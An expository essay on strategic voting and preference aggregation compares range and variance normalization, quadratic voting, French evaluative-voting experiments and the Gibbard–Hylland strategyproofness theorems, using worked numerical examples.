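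Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, simulated elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates, running 2,000 for each combination of settings. Sincere voters approved of every candidate they liked better than average. Strategic voters saw noisy signals of the candidates' support and voted by expected gain. Lehtinen counted how often the candidate with the highest total utility won. Under approval voting, that candidate won often with either kind of voter. Under plurality voting, that candidate won significantly more often with strategic voters than with sincere ones.

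In one setting, everyone who ranked x second placed x in the upper half of their utility scale, and everyone who ranked y second placed y in the lower half. When voters had noisy information about first choices only, about 87 percent of those who ranked x second also voted for x, while about 12 percent of those who ranked y second also voted for y. Strategic approval ballots thus carried a lot of information about strength of preference, although each ballot contained only yes or no answers.

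This evidence is encouraging for relative utilitarianism, but limited, because Lehtinen compares strategic voters with sincere voters whose ballots leave out most of the information about strength of preference, whereas an honest report under relative utilitarianism leaves out much less. He acknowledges that range voting would always elect the candidate with the highest total utility if ballots matched utilities, but he considers it too manipulable to rely on that. Together with the equivalence theorem, his simulations suggest that a large electorate of exaggerating voters may often reach the same result as an honest one.

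But the simulated voters responded to signals of how others would vote sincerely, without allowing for the others' strategies, so they were not in equilibrium. An equilibrium can be much worse. Suppose that 51 percent of a large electorate value P, R and Q at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other 49 percent value them at 0, 0.9 and 1. With honest reports, the compromise R wins with a total of 90 per hundred voters, against 51 for P and 49 for Q. In the equilibrium of the large-election model, P's supporters vote for P alone, because they expect R to be P's rival if their votes matter. Q's supporters vote for both Q and R to stop P. P wins with 51 votes per hundred voters, against 49 each for Q and R, and average utility falls from 0.9 to 0.51.

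P's supporters are taking a risk here, since they get almost nothing from Q and nearly as much from R as from P. They would do better to support R as well if a near tie between Q and R were more than a ninth as likely as one between P and R. The equilibrium rules this out by assumption, because Q and R both trail P. But real voters who see Q and R only two points behind in imprecise polls might reasonably think such a tie is likely enough, support R as well, and elect R.

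A little uncertainty therefore protects compromise candidates, and Lehtinen's results are consistent with this. Voters who were extremely confident in their signals often treated every near tie as impossible and voted only for their favourites, and the best candidate won less often. Lehtinen considers such confidence unrealistic and warns that rounding in his program may explain part of the effect. Better information could also do harm. When signals also reflected how strongly other voters felt, nearly all of y's supporters concluded that y was losing and also voted for their second choice, however much they liked it, and the wrong candidate sometimes won.

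His voters' errors were also independent, so they largely cancelled out among 2,001 people. With 21 voters, the best candidate won less often at every setting, although strategic voting more clearly improved on sincere voting. Errors caused by a misleading poll that everyone reads would not cancel out, even in a large electorate.

Finally, Lehtinen's simulated voters were either all sincere or all strategic. In a real group, some people are better informed or more willing to lie than others, and a mix of honest and dishonest reports can be worse than if everyone lied. Among the four combinations for Ana and Ben, the total is lowest when she exaggerates and he is honest.

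## Does scaling by variance remove the incentive to lie?

Under range normalization, a strategic voter moves every score to 0 or 1, and the formula doesn't change that ballot. Under variance normalization, moving scores to the ends of the scale raises their standard deviation, and dividing by that larger number shrinks every difference between scores on the ballot. This is the basis for the claim that variance normalization is strategyproof as long as all participants agree on how probable the outcomes are.

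MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer variance for a different reason, which is that it gives everyone an equal say. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they imagine Sophie, who has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The range formula treats one lie under the second theory as being as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony under the first, so Sophie must tell the truth even if her credence in the second theory is tiny. The second theory has so much influence under the range formula because it puts nearly all options in two clusters, one at each end of the scale. A strategic ballot under range normalization also clusters options at the two ends, and the variance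 formula reduces the influence of both the theory and the ballot.

### The best report under a fixed spread

After variance normalization, a person's scores r(x) for m options add up to 0, and their squares add up to m. For example, Ana's honest scores for A, B and C are 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30. Because the total of the squares is fixed, she can increase the square of one score only by decreasing the square of at least one other.

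For one voter among many, the expected gain from a report is still the sum over all options x of r(x) × g(x), where g(x) is the sum over y of p(x,y) × (u(x) − u(y)).

But raising a large score now uses more of the budget than raising a small one by the same amount. Going from 0 to 0.1 uses 0.01 of the budget, while going from 1 to 1.1 uses 0.21. For a small increase of fixed size, the budget used is proportional to the score r(x), and the benefit is proportional to g(x). The voter does best when the ratio of benefit to budget used is the same for every option, so the best r(x) is proportional to g(x). The values of g sum to zero, so this report also has the required mean of zero.

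The table compares Ana's best reports under the two formulas when her true utilities are still 1, 0.6 and 0. It also gives her expected gain from reporting honestly as a share of her expected gain from the best report, both measured against not voting. Her reports under the variance formula are shown on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Chance of a near tie: A–B, A–C, B–C | Best report under range | Honest share under range | Best report under variance | Honest share under variance |
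|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 1, 1, 0 | 95% | 1, 0.6, 0 | 100% |
| 3%, 1%, 3% | 1, 1, 0 | 91% | 1, 0.68, 0 | over 99% |
| 3%, 1%, 1% | 1, 0, 0 | 84% | 1, 0.26, 0 | 93% |
| 3%, 0%, 0% | 1, 0, 0 | 40% | 1, 0, 0.5 | 40% |

In the first three rows, variance normalization makes her best lie less extreme and reduces what she loses by being honest. In the last row, where only A and B can win, it doesn't help at all.

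### When the best report is honest

If all near ties have the same probability p, then g(x) equals p × m × (u(x) − mean of u). This is proportional to the honest score, so reporting honestly is best whatever the voter's utilities are.

Near ties are rarely all equally likely, but a weighted version of the formula can allow for that. It gives each option x a weight q(x), with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to calculate the mean and variance. The squared score on option x is now multiplied by q(x) in the budget, so the best report is proportional to g(x)/q(x). If p(x,y) is proportional to q(x) × q(y), then g(x) is proportional to q(x) × (u(x) − weighted mean of u). The factor q(x) cancels, and the best report is again the honest one.

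In the third row of the table, weights of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 for A, B and C would make honesty best for Ana. With three options, such weights exist whenever every pair has some chance of a near tie. Four options form six pairs but have only four weights, so usually no weights make honesty best. None do for the earlier voter who expects a near tie either between K and L or between M and N. With equal weights and equally likely ties, her best report under variance normalization gives K and M the same high score and L and N the same low one, although she prefers L to M.

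Shared beliefs matter because the formula applies one set of weights to everybody. If voters disagree about which near ties are likely, no single set can make honesty best for all of them. The shared beliefs must also fit the product form and match the weights in the formula.

Even then, honesty is best only on average, and only for a voter who can't change the odds much, so variance normalization with fixed weights is not strategyproof. For example, Ana can gain by lying even though she and Ben agree that C cannot win.

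MacAskill and colleagues choose their weights for a different purpose, which is to keep the scale the same as a person learns. They propose using the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence, because it never changes. They warn that with current probabilities, someone might have to choose an option while knowing that she would later wish she had chosen another. But a voter deciding whether to lie relies on her current probabilities. If a poll shows that C is hopeless, she has a reason to change her report, and weights fixed before the poll can't adjust for that.

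They also consider the worry that people have different priors. They answer that disagreement about probabilities already causes trouble for any attempt to combine people's preferences, so one has to assume common probabilities anyway. This assumption lets them define a common variance, but people with other beliefs will still act on those beliefs when they vote.

### Pretending not to care about options that cannot win

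When only A and B can win, g is positive for one, equally negative for the other, and zero for every other option. The best report puts A and B at opposite ends and all other options halfway between them, however much the voter likes or dislikes those options.

Here are the totals if Ben stays honest:

| Ana's report for A, B, C | Her weight, A over B | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 0.97 | 0.67, 1.55, −2.22 |
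| 1, 0, 0 | 2.12 | 0.95, 0.68, −1.63 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.76, 0.16, −0.93 |

Her old lie of 1, 0 and 0 still works, but moving C to the middle more than doubles A's lead over B. Under range normalization, she could leave C at the bottom without narrowing the gap between her scores for A and B. Variance normalization fixes the total spread of her scores, so that gap is widest when C is in the middle. This is also a bigger lie, because she now claims to prefer C to B when C is her last choice.

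Under variance normalization, the largest weight a person can put on one pair of m options is √(2m), which is 2.45 for three options and 4.47 for ten. Suppose that someone's utilities for ten options are evenly spaced and only her two favourites can win. Her honest weight on that pair is about 0.35, and lying can raise it to 4.47, about 13 times as much. Under range normalization, lying can raise her weight from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9. Variance normalization can therefore reward this lie more than range normalization does when the menu is long.

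If Ben tells the same kind of lie and reports 0, 1 and 0.5, all three totals are zero, so C, which both like least, ties for first place. With a random tie-break, Ana's expected utility is 0.53 and Ben's is 0.4. Ana would get 0.6 by going back to her honest report, which lets B win. Mutual exaggeration is therefore not an equilibrium under variance scaling, although it was under range normalization.

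One could try to remove the incentive to lie by giving C a weight of zero. Everyone with a preference between A and B, including Ana and Ben, would then have the same weight on that contest, and no one could increase it. But this would turn the contest into a majority vote, which ignores strength of preference.

### The link to quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, people pay the square of the number of votes they buy, so one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) studies the case of two alternatives. Suppose an extra vote changes the outcome with probability p, and a person would pay v to get the alternative they prefer. Each vote is worth p × v to that person, and the cost of one more vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, so they buy votes in proportion to p × v. If p is the same for everyone, votes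 are proportional to values, and the alternative with the higher total value wins. No other cost function has this property, because the cost of the next vote rises in this way only when the total cost is quadratic.

The assumption that p is the same for everyone is false in equilibrium. Lalley and Weyl show that quadratic voting is still asymptotically efficient, meaning its welfare loss becomes negligible as the group grows.

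Variance normalization uses the same quadratic cost but removes the money. It most closely resembles the version of quadratic voting in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), which gives everyone the same number of credits to divide among several issues, partly to keep rich people from having more influence. Unspent credits are worth nothing, so a person can't gain influence by caring more about everything. But they can still gain by moving credits toward close contests. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and cares equally about two yes-or-no questions. An honest division would buy about 7.1 votes on each. If the first question is three times as likely as the second to be nearly tied, the voter does better to buy about 9.5 votes on the first and 3.2 on the second.

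*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends quadratic voting to a choice among several options. People can buy votes for or against each option, and each person's payment goes to the other participants. A lottery then picks the winner, and an option's chance of winning rises steeply with its vote total. A person's best vote for each option follows the formula for g(x), with p(x,y) replaced by the expected product of x's and y's chances of winning. An extra vote for x takes probability away from y in proportion to that product.

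Voters therefore concentrate on the likely winners here too. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) analyses the same mechanism when everyone knows everyone's values. In equilibrium, a voter's vote for an option is proportional to the option's chance of winning times the difference between its value to the voter and the value the voter expects from the lottery. If A and B each have a 49 percent chance and C has 2 percent, Ana votes almost six times as strongly against B as against C, although she likes C less. Monroe and Waggoner call the equilibrium non-truthful, but they focus on how good the outcome is.

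### Does this kind of lying lead to bad results?

According to a secondhand account, the voting theorist Jameson Quinn has warned that quadratic voting encourages a more harmful kind of strategic voting than other normalizations do. The account doesn't include a full argument, but an example shows how the warning could be true.

Suppose that 48 voters value A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, another 47 value them at 0.6, 1 and 0, and the remaining five like only C. If everyone reports honestly under variance normalization, A narrowly beats B, and C is far behind. Now suppose that the first 95 voters think C has no chance, so they put their favourite at the top, its rival at the bottom and C in the middle, while the other five vote honestly. C wins with a total of 7.1, against −2.3 for A and −4.8 for B, although 95 of the 100 voters like it least. Under range normalization, the same beliefs would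 lead those 95 voters to give their favourite 1 and the other two options 0, and A would win with 48 points against 47 for B and 5 for C.

The 95 voters acted on a shared belief, and doing so made it false. The belief would have been doubtful even without the five supporters of C. If everybody scores C at zero, the totals for A and B must add up to zero, so C finishes ahead of whichever of them loses.

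Voters who expected this would score C lower. Eguia and colleagues assume that everyone's values are independent draws from the same distribution and that the voters know that distribution. They prove that, under their mechanism, the probability that the option with the highest total value wins then approaches 1 as the group grows. This holds in every equilibrium in which people with the same values follow the same strategy.

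Their reasoning is easiest to follow with three options, called first, second and third in order of average value. Voters on average prefer either of the others to the third option, so its total is negative, and the first option's total is likewise positive. In a large group, the gap between these totals becomes so wide that the third option has almost no chance against the first. The second option then competes mainly with the first, which voters on average prefer, so it can't gain enough support to win either.

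The argument requires that people can vote against options as well as for them. If they could only vote in favour, they would give all their votes to one of two front-runners, as under plurality voting. Variance normalization meets this condition because its scores can be negative.

Good results don't always require a large number of voters. In one of their examples, 300 people each value three options at either 3, 2 and 0 or 0, 2 and 3, with almost equal chances of each. The second option, a compromise, has the highest total unless one type outnumbers the other by at least two to one, and it wins more than 96 percent of the time. The same kind of compromise lost in the range-voting equilibrium described earlier, so quadratic costs don't always make strategic voting worse.

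The worst-case guarantees are weaker. For two options, Monroe and Waggoner show that, with a suitable price per vote, the expected total value in equilibrium is at least half of the best possible total, and at least 92 percent of it if the best total is a thousand times the largest value any one person puts on an option. For m options, where m is three or more, they can guarantee only 1/m of the best total, and they don't know whether that bound can be improved.

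None of these results automatically applies to variance normalization. In the paid versions, people with more at stake can buy more votes, whereas normalization gives everyone the same budget. A lottery also gives even an unpopular option some chance of winning, so voting against it always has some value.

But shared beliefs matter less than the original claim suggests. Eguia and colleagues find that their efficiency result holds under some mistaken beliefs, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to what people want. With two options, any fraction of the group can be wrong about the distribution of preferences. With more options, the result holds if the mistaken voters are still right about which option is best on average. In the 300-person example, the compromise remains the most likely winner even if everyone wrongly thinks nearly all the others are one type, though its chance of winning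 falls to somewhat above 57 percent.

The result can fail when beliefs are correlated with preferences. If supporters of a worse option overestimate their chance of changing the outcome, they buy too many votes and may win. A fixed budget keeps this mistake from affecting their votes, because doubling every p(x,y) leaves the best report unchanged. But a fixed budget doesn't help if the two sides disagree about which contest is close.

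Suppose 40 voters like only A, 60 like only B, and nobody likes C. The first group expects a close race between A and B, while the second expects one between B and C. A's supporters put all their weight on A against B. B's supporters put A in the middle and C at the bottom, which halves their weight on B against A. A wins 49 to 24, although B would have won if everyone had voted honestly. Under range normalization, B's supporters could give both rivals 0 without weakening their opposition to either, and B would win 60 to 40.

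## How do people use rating scales and point budgets in practice?

In theory, a strategic voter in a large election gives every option either the top or bottom score. French economists tested this by running mock ballots alongside the official ones at two presidential elections.

The 2017 experiment measured exaggeration most directly. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, invited people at four polling stations in Strasbourg and Hérouville-Saint-Clair to take part just after they had voted in the election. Just over half, 1,677 people, agreed. Each participant filled in an approval ballot for the eleven candidates, then graded them on a second ballot, using a scale the researchers assigned at random. Participants had no money at stake, and their ballots did not affect the election.

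The researchers counted a ballot as strategic if it used only the highest and lowest grades. These are the results from Hérouville:

| | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ballots | 350 | 311 |
| Only extreme grades, all eleven candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only extreme grades, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used both ends of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The row for the major candidates is the fairer test, because a moderate grade for someone who cannot win costs a strategic voter nothing.

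Some of the all-extreme ballots were probably honest. A voter who thinks a candidate deserves 85 percent of the maximum would round up to 3 on the short scale, but down to 4 on the longer one. Someone who exaggerates on purpose would use the ends of either scale. Since ballots were assigned at random, 8.7 percent is a rough upper limit on the share of voters who would exaggerate about all five major candidates whatever the scale. This measure misses partial exaggeration, because a voter who thinks only two candidates can win needs extreme grades for just those two and can grade the others as she likes.

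More than a third of the voters with the 0-to-5 scale didn't use its full range. Almost everyone gave somebody a 0, so most of these voters held back the top grade. A voter whose favourite gets 3 out of 5 has at most 60 percent of the possible weight on any pair of candidates. Baujard and colleagues conclude that many voters grade candidates by how closely they match the voter's own ideas, even if this reduces the voter's influence. They quote Sylvain Spinelli, the president of a French association that promotes this kind of voting, who compares such ballots to "abstaining just a bit".

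Range normalization would turn the 3 into a 1, so people who treat the ballot like a school report would no longer lose influence to those who don't. But it would also give full weight to voters who deliberately held back because they thought all the candidates were poor.

### Three explanations for moderate ballots

A voter may give moderate grades because she wants to express her real opinion, doesn't know which near ties to expect, or has too little at stake to bother voting tactically.

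Poor information alone doesn't explain why people use the middle of the scale, since even a voter who knows nothing about a large election does best to use only the ends. But as Ana's case showed, a voter who is unsure about the race loses little by being honest or not bothering with tactics.

The French ballots offer some evidence of honest grading. Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen both had a real chance of winning in 2017, and both reached the second round. Among voters who did not approve of Macron, 40 percent gave him a middle grade on the 0-to-3 scale and 45 percent did so on the 0-to-5 scale. Among those who did not approve of Le Pen, 7 percent gave her a middle grade on each scale. Voters' grades seem to have depended on how they felt about each candidate as well as on who could win.

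We can't tell from these ballots how the same people would vote if the grades counted, though, because nobody could gain by exaggerating. Voters also had little practice with the rule, and a poll that asks for a single choice is a poor guide to which candidates would be nearly tied under a sum of grades.

Allisson and Brisset (2014), in *Une approche strategique du vote*, raised the related objection that the group's experiments of 2007 and 2012 treated voting as a way of revealing preferences and neglected its role in coordinating voters. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2014) replied in *Vote par approbation, vote par note*. They took the critics' main point to be that the information voters had does not allow firm conclusions about tactical voting. This criticism is hard to answer with mock ballots alone, and Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic behaviour if a country adopted such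 a rule, because parties and the media would discuss how to use it.

Participants in 2017 also wrote down how they had cast their official votes, which do count. Baujard (2022) finds that insincere strategic votes made up less than 7 percent of votes under France's two-round rule, in which each person names one candidate. That share is low for a binding election, but a voter whose favourite is also a strong contender has no reason to vote for anyone else, so many of the sincere votes may also have been tactically sound.

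### When money depends on the result

In a laboratory, experimenters can pay participants according to which option wins, so they know what each person wants and can tell a dishonest vote from an honest one. They can also change what participants know while keeping the payments fixed, which separates the effects of poor information from those of low stakes.

*La question du vote* (Igersheim, Baujard and Laslier, 2016) reviews an experiment by Kube and Puppe (2009). Committees of three ranked four candidates under the Borda count, which gives 3 points for a first place, then 2, 1 and 0. With honest rankings, candidate *b* would beat candidate *a* by 7 points to 6. One member preferred *a* to *b* and could make *a* win by ranking *b* last. This member knew the others' preferences or, in a second version, their actual votes. Each version had 36 participants.

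Members who knew only their own preferences voted honestly 75 percent of the time, while informed members did so 31 percent of the time. Even when informed members knew the others' votes, they told the profitable lie only about half the time. When they knew only the others' preferences, they told it 13 percent of the time. In that case, about 60 percent of informed members neither voted honestly nor told the profitable lie. Half of these put b first, which secured their second choice without having to predict the others' votes.

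Information can also help voters coordinate. In another experiment that Igersheim and colleagues review, Forsythe and colleagues (1996) paid groups of 14 people. Eight were split between two candidates and liked a third least, and the other six liked the third best. The eight could beat the third candidate if they approved of both their candidates, but they often failed to. Under approval voting, the third candidate won 19 percent of the elections held without a poll and 15 percent of those held after one.

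Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, conclude that people vote strategically as long as the calculation isn't too demanding. They find that rational-choice theory predicts individual votes very well under approval and one-round voting but poorly under two-round voting. Under approval voting, participants tended to compare each candidate with the one most likely to win, much as Laslier's rule recommends.

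In *Preference Intensity in Positional Voting*, Mata Pérez, Laruelle and colleagues (2014) asked people to rank three options under the Borda count and related rules that give more points for second place. They also varied how much participants earned if their second choice won. Manipulation fell when either the points or the prize for the second choice rose. Someone who earns almost as much from her second choice has little reason to rank it last. When second place gets more points, moving a second choice up to first is less useful because it adds little to that option's total. Manipulation also varied with group size, but it did not steadily rise or fall as groups grew.

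Igersheim and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of 21 people voted on five candidates. The candidates were at points 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each voter also had a position on the line and earned 20 euros minus one euro for each point between them and the winner. When voters graded the candidates from 0 to 20, the centrist at 10 won 53 percent of 15 elections, and the moderates at 6 and 14 won the rest.

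If one person stood at each point on the line, honest range-normalized grades would total about 15.2 for the centrist and about 13.5 for each moderate. Honest voters would then have elected the centrist every time, and voters who followed Laslier's rule would have too, whichever two of these three candidates they expected to lead. The participants apparently did not consistently grade honestly or follow Laslier's rule, although 15 elections is a small sample.

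People may have lied even when the honest winner, the candidate whom honest votes would elect, wins. Behue, Favardin and Lepelley (2009), whose experiment also appears in the review, had 47 people vote in small groups. Under the Borda count, the honest winner won 41 percent of the time when one voter could gain by lying and nobody could respond, and 71 percent of the time when another voter could cancel the lie by lying too.

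### How the choice of scale changes the result

Voters treat the scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 differently, even though they are equivalent under range normalization, because subtracting the lowest grade turns the first into the second.

In 2012, 2,340 of 4,319 invited voters took part in an experiment at five French polling stations. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) compare scales of −1 to 1 in Louvigny, 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg, after weighting the ballots to match the national vote. François Hollande came first on every scale. Le Pen came fifth on the 0-to-2 scale but eighth on the −1-to-1 scale, behind three minor candidates. When 1 is added to every grade on the −1-to-1 scale so that both scales have the same range, its average grade is 0.82, against 0.56 on the 0-to-2 scale.

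Part of this gap arose because a blank counted as 0, which is the middle grade on one scale and the lowest on the other. But blanks cannot explain why Jean-Luc Mélenchon received the top grade 41 percent more often on the scale with a negative grade. The voters who used one scale lived in different towns from those who used the other, so weighting by past votes may not have removed every difference between the two groups.

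The 2017 experiment avoided both problems by counting blanks as the lowest grade and assigning scales at random within each polling station, and the effect remained. In Strasbourg, the little-known Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.14 on the 0-to-2 scale and the equivalent of 0.37 on the −1-to-1 scale, while Le Pen's average hardly changed, from 0.15 to 0.18. Voters seem reluctant to give a negative grade to a candidate they don't know, but not to one they strongly oppose.

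The leader of the mock vote also changed. Mélenchon led Benoît Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 on the 0-to-2 scale, while Hamon led by 1.28 to 1.21 on the other. Each scale had only about 250 ballots, so the reversal could be due to chance, although Hamon's rise was statistically significant. Normalization cannot correct this, because the minus sign changes how voters grade the candidates relative to one another.

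Scale length mattered less. When Baujard and colleagues divided each scale into a lower and an upper half, nearly every candidate got about the same share of grades in each half. Both honest voters and voters who use only the two ends of the scale would produce this pattern, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. Little-known candidates gained slightly from longer scales. In 2012, Baujard and colleagues found that about 9 percent of voters with the 0-to-20 scale contradicted their own approval ballots, compared with under 4 percent of those with three grades.

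A rating scale with few levels can change the winner even when voters are honest. In the experiment with candidates on a line, rounding honest grades to the nearest of three levels would put each moderate ahead of the centrist, by 14.5 to 14.

*Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues) compares laboratory voting with the 2012 field experiment. People used the different scales similarly in the laboratory but not in the field. The researchers suggest that grades, particularly negative ones, may mean something different when given to real politicians. This is plausible, but the laboratory participants also had money at stake, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

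### Dividing 100 points

Moderate reports can be dishonest. Under Adjusted Winner, a procedure devised by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, two people each divide 100 points among the disputed items. Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. The person with the higher total then transfers items, or parts of them, to the other until both have the same total by their own reports. The transfers start with the items on which the two reports differ least, in proportion.

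Suppose Ana and Ben again share a kilo of cherries and a kilo of pears. Ana truly values them at 90 and 10 points, and Ben at 60 and 40. If both are honest, Ana first gets the cherries and Ben the pears. She then gives him a third of the cherries, which leaves each of them with 60 points. If Ana knows Ben's report, she can claim to value the cherries at only 61 points. She still gets them first, but her lead looks smaller, so she has to give Ben only about a sixth of them.

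The table shows what each of them gets by their true values:

| | Ben honest: 60, 40 | Ben claims 89, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana honest: 90, 10 | Ana 60, Ben 60 | Ana 50, Ben 66 |
| Ana claims 61, 39 | Ana 74, Ben 50 | Ana 40, Ben 40 |

Each gains by lying if the other is honest. If both lie, Ben gets most of the cherries and Ana gets the pears, although she cares far more about the cherries. Both end up worse off than if they had both been honest.

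Ana's false report is less extreme than her true one would be, so an observer who counted extreme reports would think she was honest. A good test of Adjusted Winner therefore has to pay people known amounts for each item. It should also vary what they know about the other side, because to lie this way a person has to guess the other's report well.

Quadratic voting needs a similar test, because honest and strategic votes differ only when a voter learns that one contest is closer than another. Storable votes, which committee members can save from one decision for a later one, present the same difficulty. Saving votes for a decision one cares about is both honest and strategic, so an experimenter has to make an unimportant decision look close and see whether people use their votes on it.

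## Can any rule that uses strength of preference be immune to lying?

With three or more options, a strategyproof rule can respond to strength of preference only if it sometimes fails to choose an option that everybody likes best. Researchers reached this result between 1973 and 1980, first for rules without chance, then for lotteries based on rankings, and finally for lotteries based on utilities.

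### Rules that leave nothing to chance

Suppose a rule picks one option without using chance, and Ana, who prefers A to B, would get A if she scored B at 0.3 but B if she scored it at 0.6. She would then report 0.3 whatever B is really worth to her. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a strategyproof rule of this kind must therefore give the same result for any two reports with the same ranking, which means it can't use strength of preference.

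Rules based on rankings don't do much better. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule with at least three possible outcomes is strategyproof only if one person is a dictator, who always gets her favourite of those outcomes.

Gibbard's version also covers rules that ask people for scores, points or any other action. He calls an action dominant if it serves a person at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Under any rule with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, at least one person will have no dominant action for some preferences they could hold. This result doesn't depend on which ballot counts as honest.

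Under relative utilitarianism, each voter scores the options from 0 to 1, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose Ana prefers A to B and B to C, and votes with two other people. If the others score A, B and C at 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, 1, 0, she can make A win only by scoring A more than 0.9 above B. If they instead report 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, 0, 1, A can't win, and she can get B instead of C only by scoring B more than 0.5 above C. No ballot does both, so her honest ballot fails in at least one of these cases, and she would get a better result there by lying.

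The 1973 theorem doesn't apply to rules that allow ties. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) argues that one can't judge such a rule without knowing how it breaks ties. If it tosses a coin, the result of the vote is a lottery, so he studies rules that produce lotteries.

### Lotteries based on rankings

Gibbard describes two simple strategyproof lotteries. One draws a ballot at random and chooses the option ranked first on it. The other draws two options at random and uses everyone's ballots to decide between them by majority vote. A false ranking can change the result of the second lottery only by making the voter's less preferred option of the two win.

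Gibbard's theorem is that every strategyproof rule based on rankings without ties is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule uses only one person's ranking, and a duple rule can choose only between two fixed options. A mixture picks one of these rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it. Gibbard considers any such mixture "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions.

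If we also require that the rule never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, then with three or more options only random dictatorship remains. It picks one person by a lottery with fixed chances and chooses that person's favourite option. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's ballot matters only if she is picked, and then she gets whatever she put first.

Random dictatorship treats people equally if everyone has the same chance of being drawn, but it ignores everything below first place. In the earlier electorate, where 51 percent liked P best, 49 percent liked Q best and everyone valued the compromise R at 0.9, R could never win, and average utility would be about 0.5. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a more extreme example, in which 1,000 voters each have a different favourite and all rank the same option second,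 yet that option has no chance of winning.

Everyone in the electorate of P and Q supporters would prefer R for certain to the lottery. One could therefore require that a rule never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer another lottery or a certain outcome. Gibbard shows that this requirement rules out random dictatorship too, and leaves only rules with a single, permanent dictator.

### A truthful lottery that responds to strength

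*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the theorem on mixtures from rankings to ballots of any kind, as long as each person has finitely many to choose from. The theorem therefore still applies when people report utilities on a scale with a limited number of grades. But a unilateral rule can still respond to how strongly the one person whose ballot it uses feels.

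Ehlers and colleagues give an example with three options. If the person reports that the middle option is worth t on a scale from 0 to 1, the chances are:

- favourite: 1/2 − t²/4
- middle option: t/2
- least favourite: 1/2 − t/2 + t²/4

This is what Ana would get from three different reports, if B is really worth 0.6 to her:

| Ana's report for B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Her expected utility |
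|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 41% | 30% | 29% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.55 |

When Ana raises her report slightly above t, B's chance of winning rises, and each percentage point it gains takes t points from A and 1 − t points from C. She values B the same as a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C, so this trade helps her when t is below 0.6 and hurts her when t is above 0.6.

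A group could use this rule by drawing one person at random and applying it to that person's report. Nobody could gain by lying, and each option's chance of winning would depend on how strongly each person felt. But with Ana and Ben, A would win 25.5 percent of the time, B 39.5 percent and C 35 percent, although both like C least. Ana's expected utility would be about 0.49 and Ben's about 0.45, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 under an ordinary random dictatorship.

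We could use this lottery only 1 percent of the time and random dictatorship otherwise. C would then rarely win, but strength of preference would also hardly matter. Other designs exist, since van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà, in *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, exhibit a large class of strategyproof lotteries for people who maximize expected utility. (How close such rules can come to the highest total utility is a separate question.)

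### Hylland's theorem

Ana's lottery violates unanimity, the modest requirement that a rule choose an option with certainty if it is everyone's favourite. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that no rule immune to lying can both meet this requirement and respond to strength of preference.

The theorem concerns a group choosing among three or more options. Each person assigns 1 to a single favourite, 0 to a least favourite, and any values below 1 to the rest. The rule turns everyone's utilities into a lottery over the options. Such a rule satisfies unanimity and is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

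Unanimity by itself restricts the rule only when everyone agrees on the best option, but combined with strategyproofness it also determines what happens when people disagree completely.

Hylland never published the paper, and Dutta and colleagues set out to give a clearer proof. They explain why the problem is harder with utilities than with rankings. Under a strategyproof rule based on rankings, swapping two neighbouring options in one person's ranking can change only the chances of those two. If swapping B and C changed A's chance, someone who cared almost only about A could gain by reporting the wrong order. One can therefore get from any ranking to any other through a series of such swaps and easily track the effect of each. With utilities, changing a single number can shift every probability. In Ana's lottery, raising her report for B changes the chances of all three options even though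 her ranking stays the same.

### How the proof works

Suppose Paula and Quentin use a rule that always chooses an option if both say it is their favourite. The options are P, Q and R. Paula likes P best, while Quentin values Q at 1, P at 0.99 and R at 0. If Quentin claimed that P was his favourite, the rule would choose P for certain, which is worth 0.99 to him. If the rule is immune to lying, honesty must be worth at least as much to him, so R's chance can't exceed 1 percent. As P's value to Quentin approaches 1, R's chance approaches zero, leaving P and Q to share all the probability in the limit.

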